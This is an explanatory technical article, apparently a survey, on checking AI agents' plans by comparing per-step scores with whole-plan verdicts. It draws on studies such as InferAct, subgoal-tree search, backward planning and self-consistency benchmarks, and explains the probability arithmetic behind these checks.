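> Someone wanted to go out and leave the keys at home, and took the actions listed below. The instruction was to be outside with the keys. If they did what they wanted, did they also carry out the instruction?

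The model answers yes or no, or gives a probability. It checks only whether the actions fulfill the instruction, not the reverse, because actions can be more specific than the instruction. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfills a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench doesn't fulfill a request for the grey one. If the answer is no and the agent may still be in the middle of the task, InferAct also has the model judge whether the agent is on the right track.

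To limit overhead, InferAct runs only before actions with serious consequences, which Fang and colleagues picked by hand. In a simulated web shop this means clicking "Buy Now", and in a simulated household it includes heating, cooling or cleaning something. When one shopper asked for blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. InferAct caught this, but the other detectors in the comparison missed it.

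Those detectors included the direct question, a majority vote over five answers to it, its true-or-false probability, and a separate probability for every step. Fang and colleagues compared them using the *macro-F1 score*. An F1 score for failures combines the share of flagged attempts that really were failures with the share of failures that the detector flagged. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for successful attempts, and 1 is perfect. The table shows InferAct's better version first and the best rival second:

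| Model used for checking | Web shopping | Answering questions | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.83 / 0.77 |

InferAct came first in eight of the nine settings. But GPT-4 Turbo carried out all the tasks, so only the first row shows a model checking its own work. In that row, InferAct was beaten in one setting and led by only about 0.03 in the other two. The largest gain, on web shopping, came when Llama 3 checked GPT-4 Turbo's work. This isn't much evidence, particularly for the household tasks, where only 18 attempts failed. Still, it gives a developer some reason to try a different model for the backward question, though that would no longer be a model checking its own work.

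Some of GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes came from judging too strictly. For example, after the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, the model treated slicing the apple first as a possible requirement. Fang and colleagues also tried InferAct with a family of models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and performance didn't rise steadily with size.

The two-stage check is also slower and more expensive than the direct question. With GPT-4 Turbo, a two-stage check in the web shop took 4.1 seconds and cost about 1.2 cents, compared with 1.2 seconds and 0.3 cents for the direct question. But its alarms were more useful. When a simulated user gave the agent written feedback on flagged attempts, success in the shop rose from 30% to 48% over three rounds, compared with 37% when the alarms came from the direct question.

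The guess is the weak point, because many tasks can explain the same actions and the model may choose one that is too vague. For example, if a valid plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave, the model might guess that the person wanted to go out. A person can go out without having the keys, so the second stage would reject a plan that works. Fang and colleagues reduce this risk in the web shop by including examples of typical instructions in the first prompt, which show the model how detailed its guess should be.

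### Counting the subgoals that the plan meets

A yes or no doesn't show which part of a goal is missing. The model can instead split the goal into parts and judge each one:

> The goal is to be outside with the keys. List every fact that must be true at the end. Then say whether each one is true after these actions: take the keys, unlock the door, hang the keys up, leave.

The output is a list of subgoals with a verdict on each, so a program can count how many the plan meets. Here the person is outside but isn't holding the keys, so the plan meets one of the two subgoals. The developer can also see which one it misses.

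Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, use such a list to guide a search for solutions. The forward part of the search produces candidates, by extending earlier attempts or recombining pieces of them. In the backward part, the model splits the goal into subgoals and those into smaller ones, which form a tree. Every subgoal $g$ has its own test $V_g$, which gives a candidate $n$ between 0 and 1. A goal's score mixes its own test with the average score of the subgoals directly below it:

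$$s(n,g) = \alpha\, V_g(n) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\text{ch}(g)|}\sum_{g' \in \text{ch}(g)} s(n,g')$$

$\text{ch}(g)$ is the set of those subgoals, and $\alpha$ sets how much the goal's own test counts. A candidate that completely passes the test for $g$ scores 1 without further calculation. At the bottom of the tree, the score is just the test result.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the plan with the detour to the hook gets 0 on the full goal, 1 for being outside and 0 for holding the keys. Its score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.25. A plan that never gets the door open and leaves the person without the keys would score 0. Both plans fail, but the search can now rank the first as closer to the goal. As the search continues, the model splits subgoals that no candidate fully meets into finer ones, and the system scores all the candidates again.

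This is most useful when almost every attempt fails. Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several documents. Under a standard training method, 93% of the groups of attempts contained no successes, so pass-or-fail scores gave the model nothing to learn from in those groups. Accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.1% with that method but rose to 9.1% when the search supplied the attempts. On a set of logic puzzles, training with the search but without the subgoal scores was no better than training without the search, and sometimes worse.

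The improvement was smaller when the search was used to find answers for a finished model. On competition maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model answered 49% correctly with the search and 47% with majority voting. In these experiments the model had no access to a correct answer, so it wrote the test for the full goal as well as the tests for the subgoals. On the maths problems, these tests were small programs that a computer ran, but the model decided what they should test.

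A check on a plan also depends on the model's list of subgoals. If the model lists "door unlocked" and "person outside" but omits the keys, the plan with the detour meets every subgoal on the list. A plan that meets nine subgoals out of ten still fails. For a forward-backward check, the verdict should be yes only if the list is complete and the plan meets everything on it.

People can also write the questions in advance. The system in *Semantic World Models* (2025) uses a fixed set of questions for each task, such as whether the robot's gripper is touching the block, and their desired answers. A model predicts the answers for a sequence of actions, and the system computes a weighted sum of the probabilities of the desired ones. It asks about the first part of the sequence, then about progressively longer parts, because rewarding early progress led to better plans. At the finest setting, it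 judges the sequence after every action and again as a whole, which is close to what a forward-backward check needs, but it combines all these judgements into one value.

### Planning backwards is a different task

Backward verification judges a finished plan. In backward planning, the model starts with the goal and writes the actions in reverse, which produces a new plan that still needs to be checked. For example, if the goal is for a person to be outside with the keys, their last action must be to leave, which requires an unlocked door, which requires the keys.

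Backward planning is attractive when few paths lead to the goal. In *Thinking Forward and Backward*, Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) give the example of a robot heading to a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. The hallway is the only way back from the bedroom, but there may be many directions to explore from the starting point. They tested GPT-4o on finding shortest paths through networks, turning one list of numbers into another, and Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks.

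The model planned worse backwards than forwards in every setting. On one kind of network with one-way connections, it found the shortest path 62.5% of the time going forwards and 29% going backwards. In Blocksworld the figures were 39.5% and 20.5%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from language models producing text from left to right and from biases in the training data.

Ren and colleagues' solution was to swap the start and the goal, have the model plan forwards in the swapped problem, and then reverse the resulting plan. The model made up to six attempts, each on either the original or the swapped problem, and checked its candidate plans before submitting one. They report that this raised success by 4–24% over planning only forwards, except in one setting where every method was already close to 100%. For example, success rose from 62.5% to 80% on the one-way networks and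 from 39.5% to 48.5% in Blocksworld.

This gain came from planning in both directions, which gave the model more varied candidates and let it use the easier direction. The gain isn't evidence for backward verification, because the model also checked its own plans in the forward-only condition. The checking was still necessary, but it could fail badly, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo approved every Blocksworld plan it wrote.

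The poor results for backward planning don't imply that models are bad at backward verification. To check whether the person ends up outside with the keys, a model can follow the actions in their normal order. Only some questions, such as those about a hidden starting fact or inverse actions, require it to reason backward.

### The nearest thing to a full check

No published system appears to run the full forward-backward check, in which one model gives both the step scores and the verdict on the whole plan. The check would be a small addition to an existing agent, so some developers may use it without having written about it. But there seem to be no published measurements of how well it works.

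Fang and colleagues came closest to running this check. One of the detectors they compared had the model give a probability for every step of an attempt, then multiplied the probabilities. Another asked the same model whether the whole attempt was correct. With GPT-4 Turbo, which had also carried out the tasks, they therefore had both step scores and an overall verdict from the model on its own attempts. They reported how accurate each detector was, but not how often the two disagreed or which was right when they did.

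On average over the nine settings, the step-by-step detector had a macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the direct question and 0.56 for its true-or-false probability. This is limited evidence for step scores over whole-plan verdicts, because the step-by-step prompt showed the model the complete attempt, including everything that happened after each step. The system also tuned the cut-off for the probabilities on 50 examples, which it couldn't do for a plain "correct" or "incorrect". Multiplying the step scores penalises long attempts, just as it does long descriptions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of only 0.60.

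Ren and colleagues' model produced step checks and a verdict on the whole plan in a single reply. For a path through a network, it checked each connection in turn and then labelled the path valid or invalid. The prompt included examples of basing the verdict on those checks, so the two should agree unless the model makes an error. A contradiction would therefore be stronger evidence of an error in the reply than of a fault in the plan.

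Some systems make other comparisons. The system in *As Expected?* discards the rest of a batch of actions when an observation doesn't match the model's prediction. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that predicts the consequences of actions without using language. It can predict the end state of a sequence of actions directly or through an intermediate state, and the planner can penalise sequences for which the two predictions differ. The penalty doesn't measure whether the actions achieve the task, since both predictions can be the same wrong end state.

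The table shows what each system uses in place of the two halves. "Same model" means the model that wrote the answer or plan also answers the backward question.

| System | Scored forward | Asked backward | Same model? | What happens to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Nothing, the model only writes candidate answers | Are the facts consistent, or what is the hidden number? | Yes | The backward score ranks the candidates |
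| Jiang and colleagues (FOBAR) | Each answer's share of the votes | What is the hidden number? | Yes | Multiplied into a ranking |
| Lee and colleagues (ReFeri) | Probability of the answer given worked examples | How much does the answer help reconstruct an example? | Often not | Subtracted to give a ranking |
| *Self-Corrective Task Planning by Inverse Prompting* | Nothing | Do the inverse actions restore the start? | Yes | Restored state compared with the original |
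| Li and colleagues (DV-VLN) | Nothing before the backward questions | Is this move correct, and which landmark is hidden? | Apparently | Added into a ranking of single moves |
| Fang and colleagues (InferAct) | Nothing | What task do these actions serve, and does it fulfil the real one? | Only with GPT-4 Turbo | Inferred task compared with the real task |
| Fang and colleagues (rival detectors) | Probability of each step | Is the whole attempt correct? | Only with GPT-4 Turbo | Evaluated separately, never compared |
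| Xu and colleagues | Nothing | Which subgoals does the candidate meet? | The model writes the subgoals, but the tests vary | Averaged into a ranking |
| *Semantic World Models* | Outcome questions about part of the sequence | The same questions about all of it | One model answers both | Added into one value |
| Ren and colleagues | Nothing, the model only writes candidate plans | Is this plan valid, or which is the shortest? | Yes | The verdict selects a plan |
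| *Verify–Backtrack Loop* | Nothing | Is the current goal completed, misaligned or blocked? | Yes | The verdict determines the next goal |
| Singhi and colleagues | Average of yes-or-no verdicts on each action | Nothing | No, a separate verifier | The step score ranks the actions |
| *Fast LeWorldModel* | End state predicted by way of an intermediate point | End state predicted in one jump | Yes, but not a language model | Compared, and the difference counts as a penalty |

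## When step scores and a whole-plan verdict contradict each other

Step scores and a whole-plan verdict can differ without either being wrong. In the plan with the detour to the hook, the person can carry out all four actions but still ends up without the keys, so approving every action and rejecting the plan are both correct. The scores and the verdict contradict each other only if they can't both be true, which depends on what the step scores measure.

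### Four combinations of yes and no

Suppose the model answers yes to a step if the person can carry it out at that point, and yes to the whole plan if the person ends up outside with the keys.

| Steps | Plan | Innocent explanation | When it is a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | Yes | The plan works | Never |
| All yes | No | An action is missing, or one action undoes another | If carrying out the actions guarantees the goal |
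| At least one no | Yes | The goal didn't need that action | If the goal depends on that action |
| At least one no | No | The faulty action ruins the plan | Never |

"Get keys, unlock door" is missing an action. Both actions are possible, but the person is still in the hall. In the detour to the hook, one action undoes another. Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, call an action a *threat* if it could come between the action that makes a fact true and the action that needs that fact, and make the fact false again. Their planning program treats the goal as a final action whose preconditions are the facts that must hold at the end, so hanging up the keys threatens the goal just as it would threaten any later action that needed the keys.

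A developer can use this technique for the forward move by adding a fifth action, "stop here, outside and holding the keys". A model that has followed the plan should answer no to it. If the model answers yes to all five actions but rejects the plan, its answers contradict each other.

When a model approves every step but rejects the whole plan, a wrong order can sometimes explain the contradiction without any mistake in the step scores. It depends on what the developer asked about each step. In the plan "unlock door, get keys, leave", the person can't unlock the door at the start. If the question was whether each action is possible at that point, the first answer should be no, so three yeses would include a mistake that the whole-plan verdict helped reveal. If the question was only whether each action belongs in a plan for getting out with the keys, three yeses are correct and only the order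 is wrong.

The third row also depends on how the whole-plan question is worded. Suppose the plan includes switching off a hall lamp that doesn't exist. Under the strict definition of a valid plan, one impossible action makes the whole plan invalid, so a model contradicts itself if it calls this action impossible and the plan valid. If the question is only whether the person will end up outside with the keys, there is no contradiction, because someone who skips the lamp still gets there. A detour can also be possible but pointless, such as hanging up the keys and taking them again before leaving. In that case, a model can correctly call those two actions useless and the plan successful.

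In the last row the answers agree, but perhaps for unrelated reasons. The model might reject the step of hanging up the keys, then reject the whole plan because it wrongly treats the door as still locked. Comparing only the yes-or-no answers won't reveal this.

### The chance that every step works

With probabilities, the comparison needs some arithmetic. Let $p_t$ be the chance that step $t$ works, given that all the earlier steps worked. The chance that all $n$ steps work is then the product:

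$$P(\text{all work}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each score already accounts for the earlier steps. One way to request this kind of score is with a step prompt that describes the state after the earlier actions have gone to plan.

Draper and colleagues describe a robot that must paint a widget, ship it and notify its supervisor. Shipping succeeds only if the widget has no flaw, which has a probability of 0.7, and painting works with a probability of 0.95. The plan's probability of success is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

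When the model scores each step separately, without assuming anything about the others, the product of the scores can be far from the plan's real chance of success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each have a one-half chance of success, so the product is one quarter. The real chance that both succeed is one half if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one of them succeeds each time. The individual scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases.

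Separate scores $q_1, \dots, q_n$ can still confine the answer to a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all work}) \;\le\; \min_t\, q_t$$

If a plan has eight steps with a score of 0.95 each, each step fails in five of 100 attempts. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so 8 × 5 = 40 attempts fail and 60 succeed. In the best case all eight steps fail in the same five attempts, perhaps because they all need a network connection that was down, and the other 95 attempts succeed. The product of the eight scores, 0.66, lies between these extremes.

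| Steps at 0.95 each | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The kind of score the developer has matters little for short plans. But in a twenty-step plan, separate scores of 0.95 for each step are compatible with a whole-plan score anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

### A limit from above but not from below

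These formulas give the chance that every step works, whereas the whole-plan verdict is about whether the plan reaches the goal. If the goal requires every step, the plan's chance of success can't be higher than the chance that every step works, or than the chance that the least likely step works. For example, if unlocking a door is the only way out, a score of 0.3 for that step contradicts a score of 0.8 for the escape plan.

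High step scores, by contrast, don't set a minimum for the plan. *Logic and Probability* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why with a theorem about valid arguments, those whose conclusion must be true if their premises are. In such an argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Eight premises with an uncertainty of 0.05 each leave the conclusion with an uncertainty of at most 0.40, which again gives a lower bound of 0.60 on its probability. But "all eight steps work, so the goal is achieved" is a valid argument only if the steps are enough to achieve the goal. If they aren't, the theorem doesn't apply. In the detour plan, the model gave its actions 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, and a whole-plan verdict of 0.02 would be coherent with those scores.

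When the goal needs every step, the gap between the two judgements even has a meaning:

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{all work}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{all work})$$

The last factor is the chance that the steps are enough. Suppose the model scores eight steps at 0.95, each on the assumption that the earlier ones worked, and gives the whole plan 0.33. The step scores multiply to about 0.66, and dividing 0.33 by 0.66 gives 0.5, so the scores imply an even chance that the plan leaves something out. A verdict of 0.9 would contradict these step scores, because the division would give a probability above 1. If the model had scored each step at 0.95 without assuming that the earlier ones worked, a verdict of 0.9 would be consistent, since it is below the upper bound of 0.95. Whether the scores contradict the verdict can therefore depend on how the developer worded the step question.

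The upper limit disappears for steps that the goal can do without. The general formula for one step is:

$$P(\text{goal}) = P(\text{works})\,P(\text{goal} \mid \text{works}) + P(\text{fails})\,P(\text{goal} \mid \text{fails})$$

The last term is zero for a needed step, but not for a step with a backup. Draper and colleagues point out that their robot can raise its chances by painting the widget more than once. If each attempt with a worse paint had only a 60% chance of working, two independent attempts would leave the widget painted with a chance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, higher than the score of either attempt. An agent that improvises when something fails has backups that don't appear in the plan, so a verdict higher than the plan's lowest step score doesn't prove there is an error.

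*Logic and Probability* gives a refined version of the theorem that allows for this. It weights each premise by how essential it is. A premise that the conclusion doesn't need, such as one about a harmless detour, has a weight of 0, however doubtful it is. Two premises that can replace each other have a weight of 0.5 each. For the two attempts at painting, the uncertainty is then at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the chance of a painted widget is at least 0.6. The unweighted sum guarantees only 0.2.

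Converting probabilities to yes or no can also make the step scores and the plan verdict disagree when neither is wrong. Eight steps at 0.9 all pass a threshold of 0.5, but their product is 0.43, so the plan fails the same threshold even though no step is missing, out of order or undone. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests whether language models reject the inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both". The standard counterexample is a lottery, where each ticket will probably lose but it isn't probable that they all will. The reverse inference is valid, since if both are probable together, each is probable alone. So "the plan will probably succeed, but this necessary step probably won't work" is still a contradiction if the developer uses one threshold for both. With a threshold of 0.8 for steps and 0.5 for plans, a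 necessary step at 0.7 fails and a plan at 0.6 passes, although the two probabilities are consistent.

### Scores of relevance and usefulness

All of this assumes that a step score is the chance that the step works, but many scores measure something else. SayCan, for example, uses text probabilities from its language model, which are split among all the possible next lines. If getting the keys and putting on a coat are equally sensible first actions, neither can score above 0.5, although both are almost certain to work. Eight such choices in a row, each scoring 0.5, have a product of about 0.004. That product measures how predictable the list of actions is, and the plan may still be excellent.

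Multiplying relevance ratings is meaningless because they aren't probabilities. A rating of "eight out of ten for usefulness" doesn't describe an event that could have a 0.8 chance of happening.

Scores that predict the success of the whole attempt, like those Hathidara trained, are probabilities, but each already includes the risk of all the later steps. In the eight-step example, if completing every step is enough to reach the goal, this score should be 0.66 before the plan starts, 0.70 after the first step has worked and 0.95 before the last step. Multiplying the eight scores would count the later risks repeatedly and give 0.16. The first action's score can instead be compared directly with the whole-plan verdict, and the two should be equal if both assume that the rest of the plan will be carried out.

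| What a step score means | What it requires of the whole-plan verdict, if the goal needs every step |
|---|---|
| Chance that the step works, given that the earlier ones did | At most the product of the scores |
| Chance that the step works, judged separately | At most the lowest score |
| Chance that the whole attempt succeeds from here | Equal to the first score |
| Chance that the model writes this action next | Nothing |
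| Rating of relevance or usefulness | Nothing |

Developers also combine step scores in other ways. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers the last score, the lowest score and the average. The lowest score is the upper bound described above, so it tends to overstate a long plan's chance of success. The average can hide a fatal step. Seven steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.84, but if the goal needs all eight steps, the plan has at most a 5% chance of success.

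### Compositional consistency

In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how often models contradict themselves like this. They replaced part of a problem with the model's own answer to that part and checked whether the final answer stayed the same. For example, a model that answers 6 to "2 × 3" should give the same result for "2 × 3 + 4" and "6 + 4". This differs from *generator-validator consistency*, which is whether a model approves the answers it writes.

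Let $p$ be the part, $g(p)$ the model's answer to it, and $f(p', p)$ the full problem, made by putting $p$ into a template $p'$ such as "_ + 4". The sign $\sim$ means "has the same meaning as". Chen and colleagues call a model *compositionally consistent* if, for all such problems:

$$p \sim g(p) \quad\text{and}\quad g(f(p', p)) \sim g(f(p', g(p)))$$

The left half requires the answer to the part to be correct. The right half requires the two final answers to match. If exactly one half holds, the model is inconsistent. If neither holds, the case doesn't count either way, because a wrong answer to the part gives no reason to expect matching final answers. With made-up answers, the four cases look like this:

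| Answer to 2 × 3 | Answer to 2 × 3 + 4 | Answer after substitution | How Chen and colleagues count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Consistent |
| 6 | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Inconsistent |
| 7 | 11 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Inconsistent |
| 7 | 10 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Not counted |

The definition mixes agreement with correctness, so it classifies the last two rows the wrong way round for a forward-backward check. If a model gives 2 × 3 as 7 and answers 11 both times, its answers are consistent but share an error, which comparing them can't detect. The answers in the last row are inconsistent, because if 2 × 3 is 7 and 7 + 4 is 11, then 2 × 3 + 4 can't be 10. A check could flag that case without the right answer, but the definition leaves it out.

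Chen and colleagues ran the test between August 2022 and June 2023, on several versions of GPT-3 and on GPT-4. One task was arithmetic, with 400 random expressions that used numbers up to 999 and brackets nested up to five deep. The other was translating questions about US geography into a formal query language. The best models were consistent less than half the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on the queries. The query figure is an upper bound, because a model counted as consistent if its translation of part of a question appeared anywhere in its translation of the whole question.

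In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the model answered the part correctly but its final answers didn't match. In one failure on the geography questions, a model might translate "Texas" correctly on its own but differently inside "how many people live in Texas?" These results are out of date because the models were old and had to answer without first working through the problem in writing.

The pattern still appears in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), where models answered both parts of a two-part question correctly but got the whole question wrong in up to 18% of cases. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) compared direct answers with answers built up from two sub-questions, which takes three model calls and no answer key. Across twelve models without built-in reasoning, those whose two answers matched more often were also more accurate,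 with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 on four sets of questions. Agreement also helped to predict which individual answers were right, even after Bottman and colleagues accounted for how much the model's answers varied between samples. For five reasoning models, they took the sub-questions from the model's own written reasoning, and the comparison still added some information.

One of their examples shows how a disagreement can come from the way a question is split. Asked which mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to, a model correctly answered Greek mythology. When the question was split in two, the model named his birthplace as Sicyon, then answered "What is Sicyon a part of?" with "Corinthia", the region around it. That answer is reasonable, since the second question didn't mention mythology. A step prompt that omits part of the goal could cause a false alarm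 in the same way.

### Contradictions about dates, maps and families

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in much simpler material. They asked twelve models to compare every pair in a set, for example which of two historical figures came first. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier figure to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, with A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer must be wrong, which is clear without checking any dates. The inconsistency score is the smallest share of arrows that must be reversed to remove all the loops. Computing this exactly is too slow in general, so they used an approximation that may overstate it.

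On recent figures such as Steve Jobs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 4%. On ancient and medieval figures, such as the Latin poet Hugh Primas, their scores rose to 10% and 15%, presumably because the models had to guess more. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored about 26% on both sets. None of the twelve models was fully consistent across all the tasks.

Lin and colleagues also gave the models a fictional map of twenty places. When the prompt listed coordinates, GPT-4o got every comparison right. When it gave each place's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o had to add up a chain of moves and got more than 70% wrong. The reasoning model o4-mini's error rate stayed at 3% or below. Following such a chain is much like tracking the effects of a plan's actions. These percentages measure errors against answers fixed by the prompt, so they don't show how often the models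 contradicted themselves. The same is true of a puzzle about an 11-person family tree, on which o4-mini got 2% wrong and DeepSeek-R1 10%. But one pair of DeepSeek-R1's answers did contradict each other, making the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

### Do current models' probabilities fit together?

A model that scores a whole plan higher than one of its necessary steps is committing a version of the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Recent models rarely make this mistake in its simple form. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made it on the English questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

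That result may be less reliable than it looks. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model, on the best-known version of the problem. Jev had to choose whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 trials. On an edited version with the same logic, it chose wrongly in all 500 and gave the correct option an average probability of only 2–3%. Psychologists have used the original version since 1983, so Jev may have learned its answer without learning the rule behind it.

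Even the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, holds only roughly. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested it on 480 pairs of questions. Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the difference was 0.293 when Li and colleagues read the probability from its first token, and 0.122 when the model stated a probability. With the first-token method, it answered no to both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

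So in a forward-backward check, a verdict slightly above the weakest step's score is weak evidence of anything. A developer can roughly estimate the margin by asking the model how likely the plan is to achieve the goal and, in a separate call, how likely it is to fail. If the two answers add up to 1.1 instead of 1, a gap of 0.05 between the verdict and a step score isn't worth acting on.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the formula that links a plan's success to one of its steps. His questions weren't about plans. In one of them, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of the sources is either careful or careless. The model gives the chance of closure directly. In separate calls, it gives the chance that the source is careful, and the chance of closure in each case. For that question the correct figures are:

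$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

A coherent model's direct answer matches the sum calculated from its other four numbers, whether or not those numbers are correct. On average, the direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of that sum. The other five models had larger gaps, and reasoning longer about the same question didn't shrink them.

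Some of the gaps came from wording. Potash asked some of the questions in three ways and found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several versions of a question would shrink them. Many of Gemini's stayed the same across the different wordings, so averaging wouldn't help with those.

The gaps were close to zero for short calculations where the prompt stated every number. They were largest for claims with several parts, where the evidence was given in words such as "usually". Near a probability of 50%, the average gaps on those questions would be about 4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Plans are more like these questions than the calculations, since a plan has many parts and usually comes without numbers.

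A large gap between a model's direct answer and the figure built up from the parts was a sign of error. In every model, direct answers with a large gap were on average at least twice as far from the truth as those with a small one. But which figure was more accurate depended on the model. When the gap was large, the built-up figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5, so a developer who always trusted the built-up figure would have made Haiku's answers worse.

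## What systems do when the two judgements disagree

A contradiction between step scores and a whole-plan verdict doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose the model answers yes to every action in "get keys, unlock door, leave", including a final "stop here, outside and holding the keys", and then answers that the plan fails. The verdict is a false rejection, and a system that rewrites the plan will probably make it worse. If the plan had included the detour to the hook, the model could have given the same answers, but the verdict would have been right and the plan would have needed rewriting.

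Developers have built systems that rewrite the plan, change the goal the agent is working on, look for the faulty step or decline to act. Researchers have also trained models to give more consistent judgements. All of these results come from related settings rather than from a full forward-backward check.

### Rewriting the plan until a judge has no objections

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had one language model, the judge, criticise a plan and another, the planner, revise it. The plans were records of people carrying out household tasks in a simulator, with many detours and mistakes. The judge read the goal and the whole list of actions, commented on each action in turn, and marked the ones to remove. It then listed anything still needed to reach the goal. The planner made these changes and the judge reviewed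 the new version. This repeated until the judge found nothing to change, or for five rounds at most.

In the plan with the detour to the hook, the judge should mark "hang up keys" for removal, which leaves a valid plan. It could instead report that "get keys" is missing before "leave", which also produces a valid but longer plan.

The share of plans that needed no further changes was 62% after one round, 89% after two and 96.5% after three. A conference poster by Hariharan and colleagues describes the 96.5% as "fixed", but the figure only means that the judge had stopped objecting to those plans, and a judge that never objected would reach 100% in the first round.

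A comparison with human labels on 1,408 actions is more informative. In the table, "found" is the share of real errors that the judge flagged, and "correct" is the share of its flags that pointed to real errors. In the repeated version, the same model was both judge and planner.

| Judge | Found, one pass | Correct, one pass | Found, repeated | Correct, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
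| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75% | 89% |

DeepSeek-R1 never flagged a good action, but it missed about a third of the errors, and further rounds didn't help it find them. A plan can therefore stop changing while many of its errors remain.

The loop can also damage a valid plan, because the planner applies every flag without checking it. In one example, a person setting a dinner table put down a plate and then picked up a second one. The judge wrongly flagged the second pickup for removal as a pointless repetition. When o4-mini was the judge and DeepSeek-R1 the planner, 20% of the flags were wrong.

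Hariharan and colleagues assume that a round of revision doesn't increase the expected number of errors. They then state that the number $E$ shrinks by at least a fixed fraction $\delta$ each round:

$$\mathbb{E}[E^{(k+1)}] \le (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[E^{(k)}]$$

This doesn't follow from the assumption, since the assumption would also hold for a loop that left every error in place. The settling figures don't establish it either, because they measure the judge's objections rather than the errors.

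### Adding a prerequisite or returning to an earlier goal

An agent already carrying out a plan may need a more specific response than "revise it". The system in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* extends ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. It adds a stack of goals, with the user's task at the bottom and the agent's current goal at the top. The model judges whether the top goal serves the task and whether the agent can pursue it now. It does this when a goal reaches the top, after a failure, and after any major change in the situation.

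| The model's judgement of the top goal | What the system does |
|---|---|
| It is complete | Removes it and returns to the goal below |
| It doesn't serve the task | Drops it and returns to the goal below |
| It serves the task, but something specific is missing | Puts the missing prerequisite on top |
| It serves the task and is possible | Lets the agent act |

A "no" for the top goal can mean either that it needs an extra action first or that it shouldn't be there at all. If the goal is to unlock the door and the person has no keys, the system adds "get the keys" above it. If the goal is to hang up the keys, the system should drop it.

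When the agent fails twice in a row at the same goal, the model also diagnoses the cause. If a prerequisite is missing, the system adds it to the stack, and if the fault is temporary, the agent tries again. If the model has broken the task down badly or reached a dead end, the system returns to the goal below the current one on the stack.

In one test, an agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through simulated phone and payment apps. Its first request failed because it hadn't logged in. The plain ReAct agent kept sending unauthorised requests and badly formed logins until it ran out of steps, and it passed one of the task's ten checks. With the goal stack, the model identified that it had to log in first, and the agent passed all ten.

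The benefit varied a lot between models. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the success rate rose from 9% to 31% with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, but only from 30% to 32% with GPT-4o. The Qwen agent also processed about twice as much text per attempt on those tasks.

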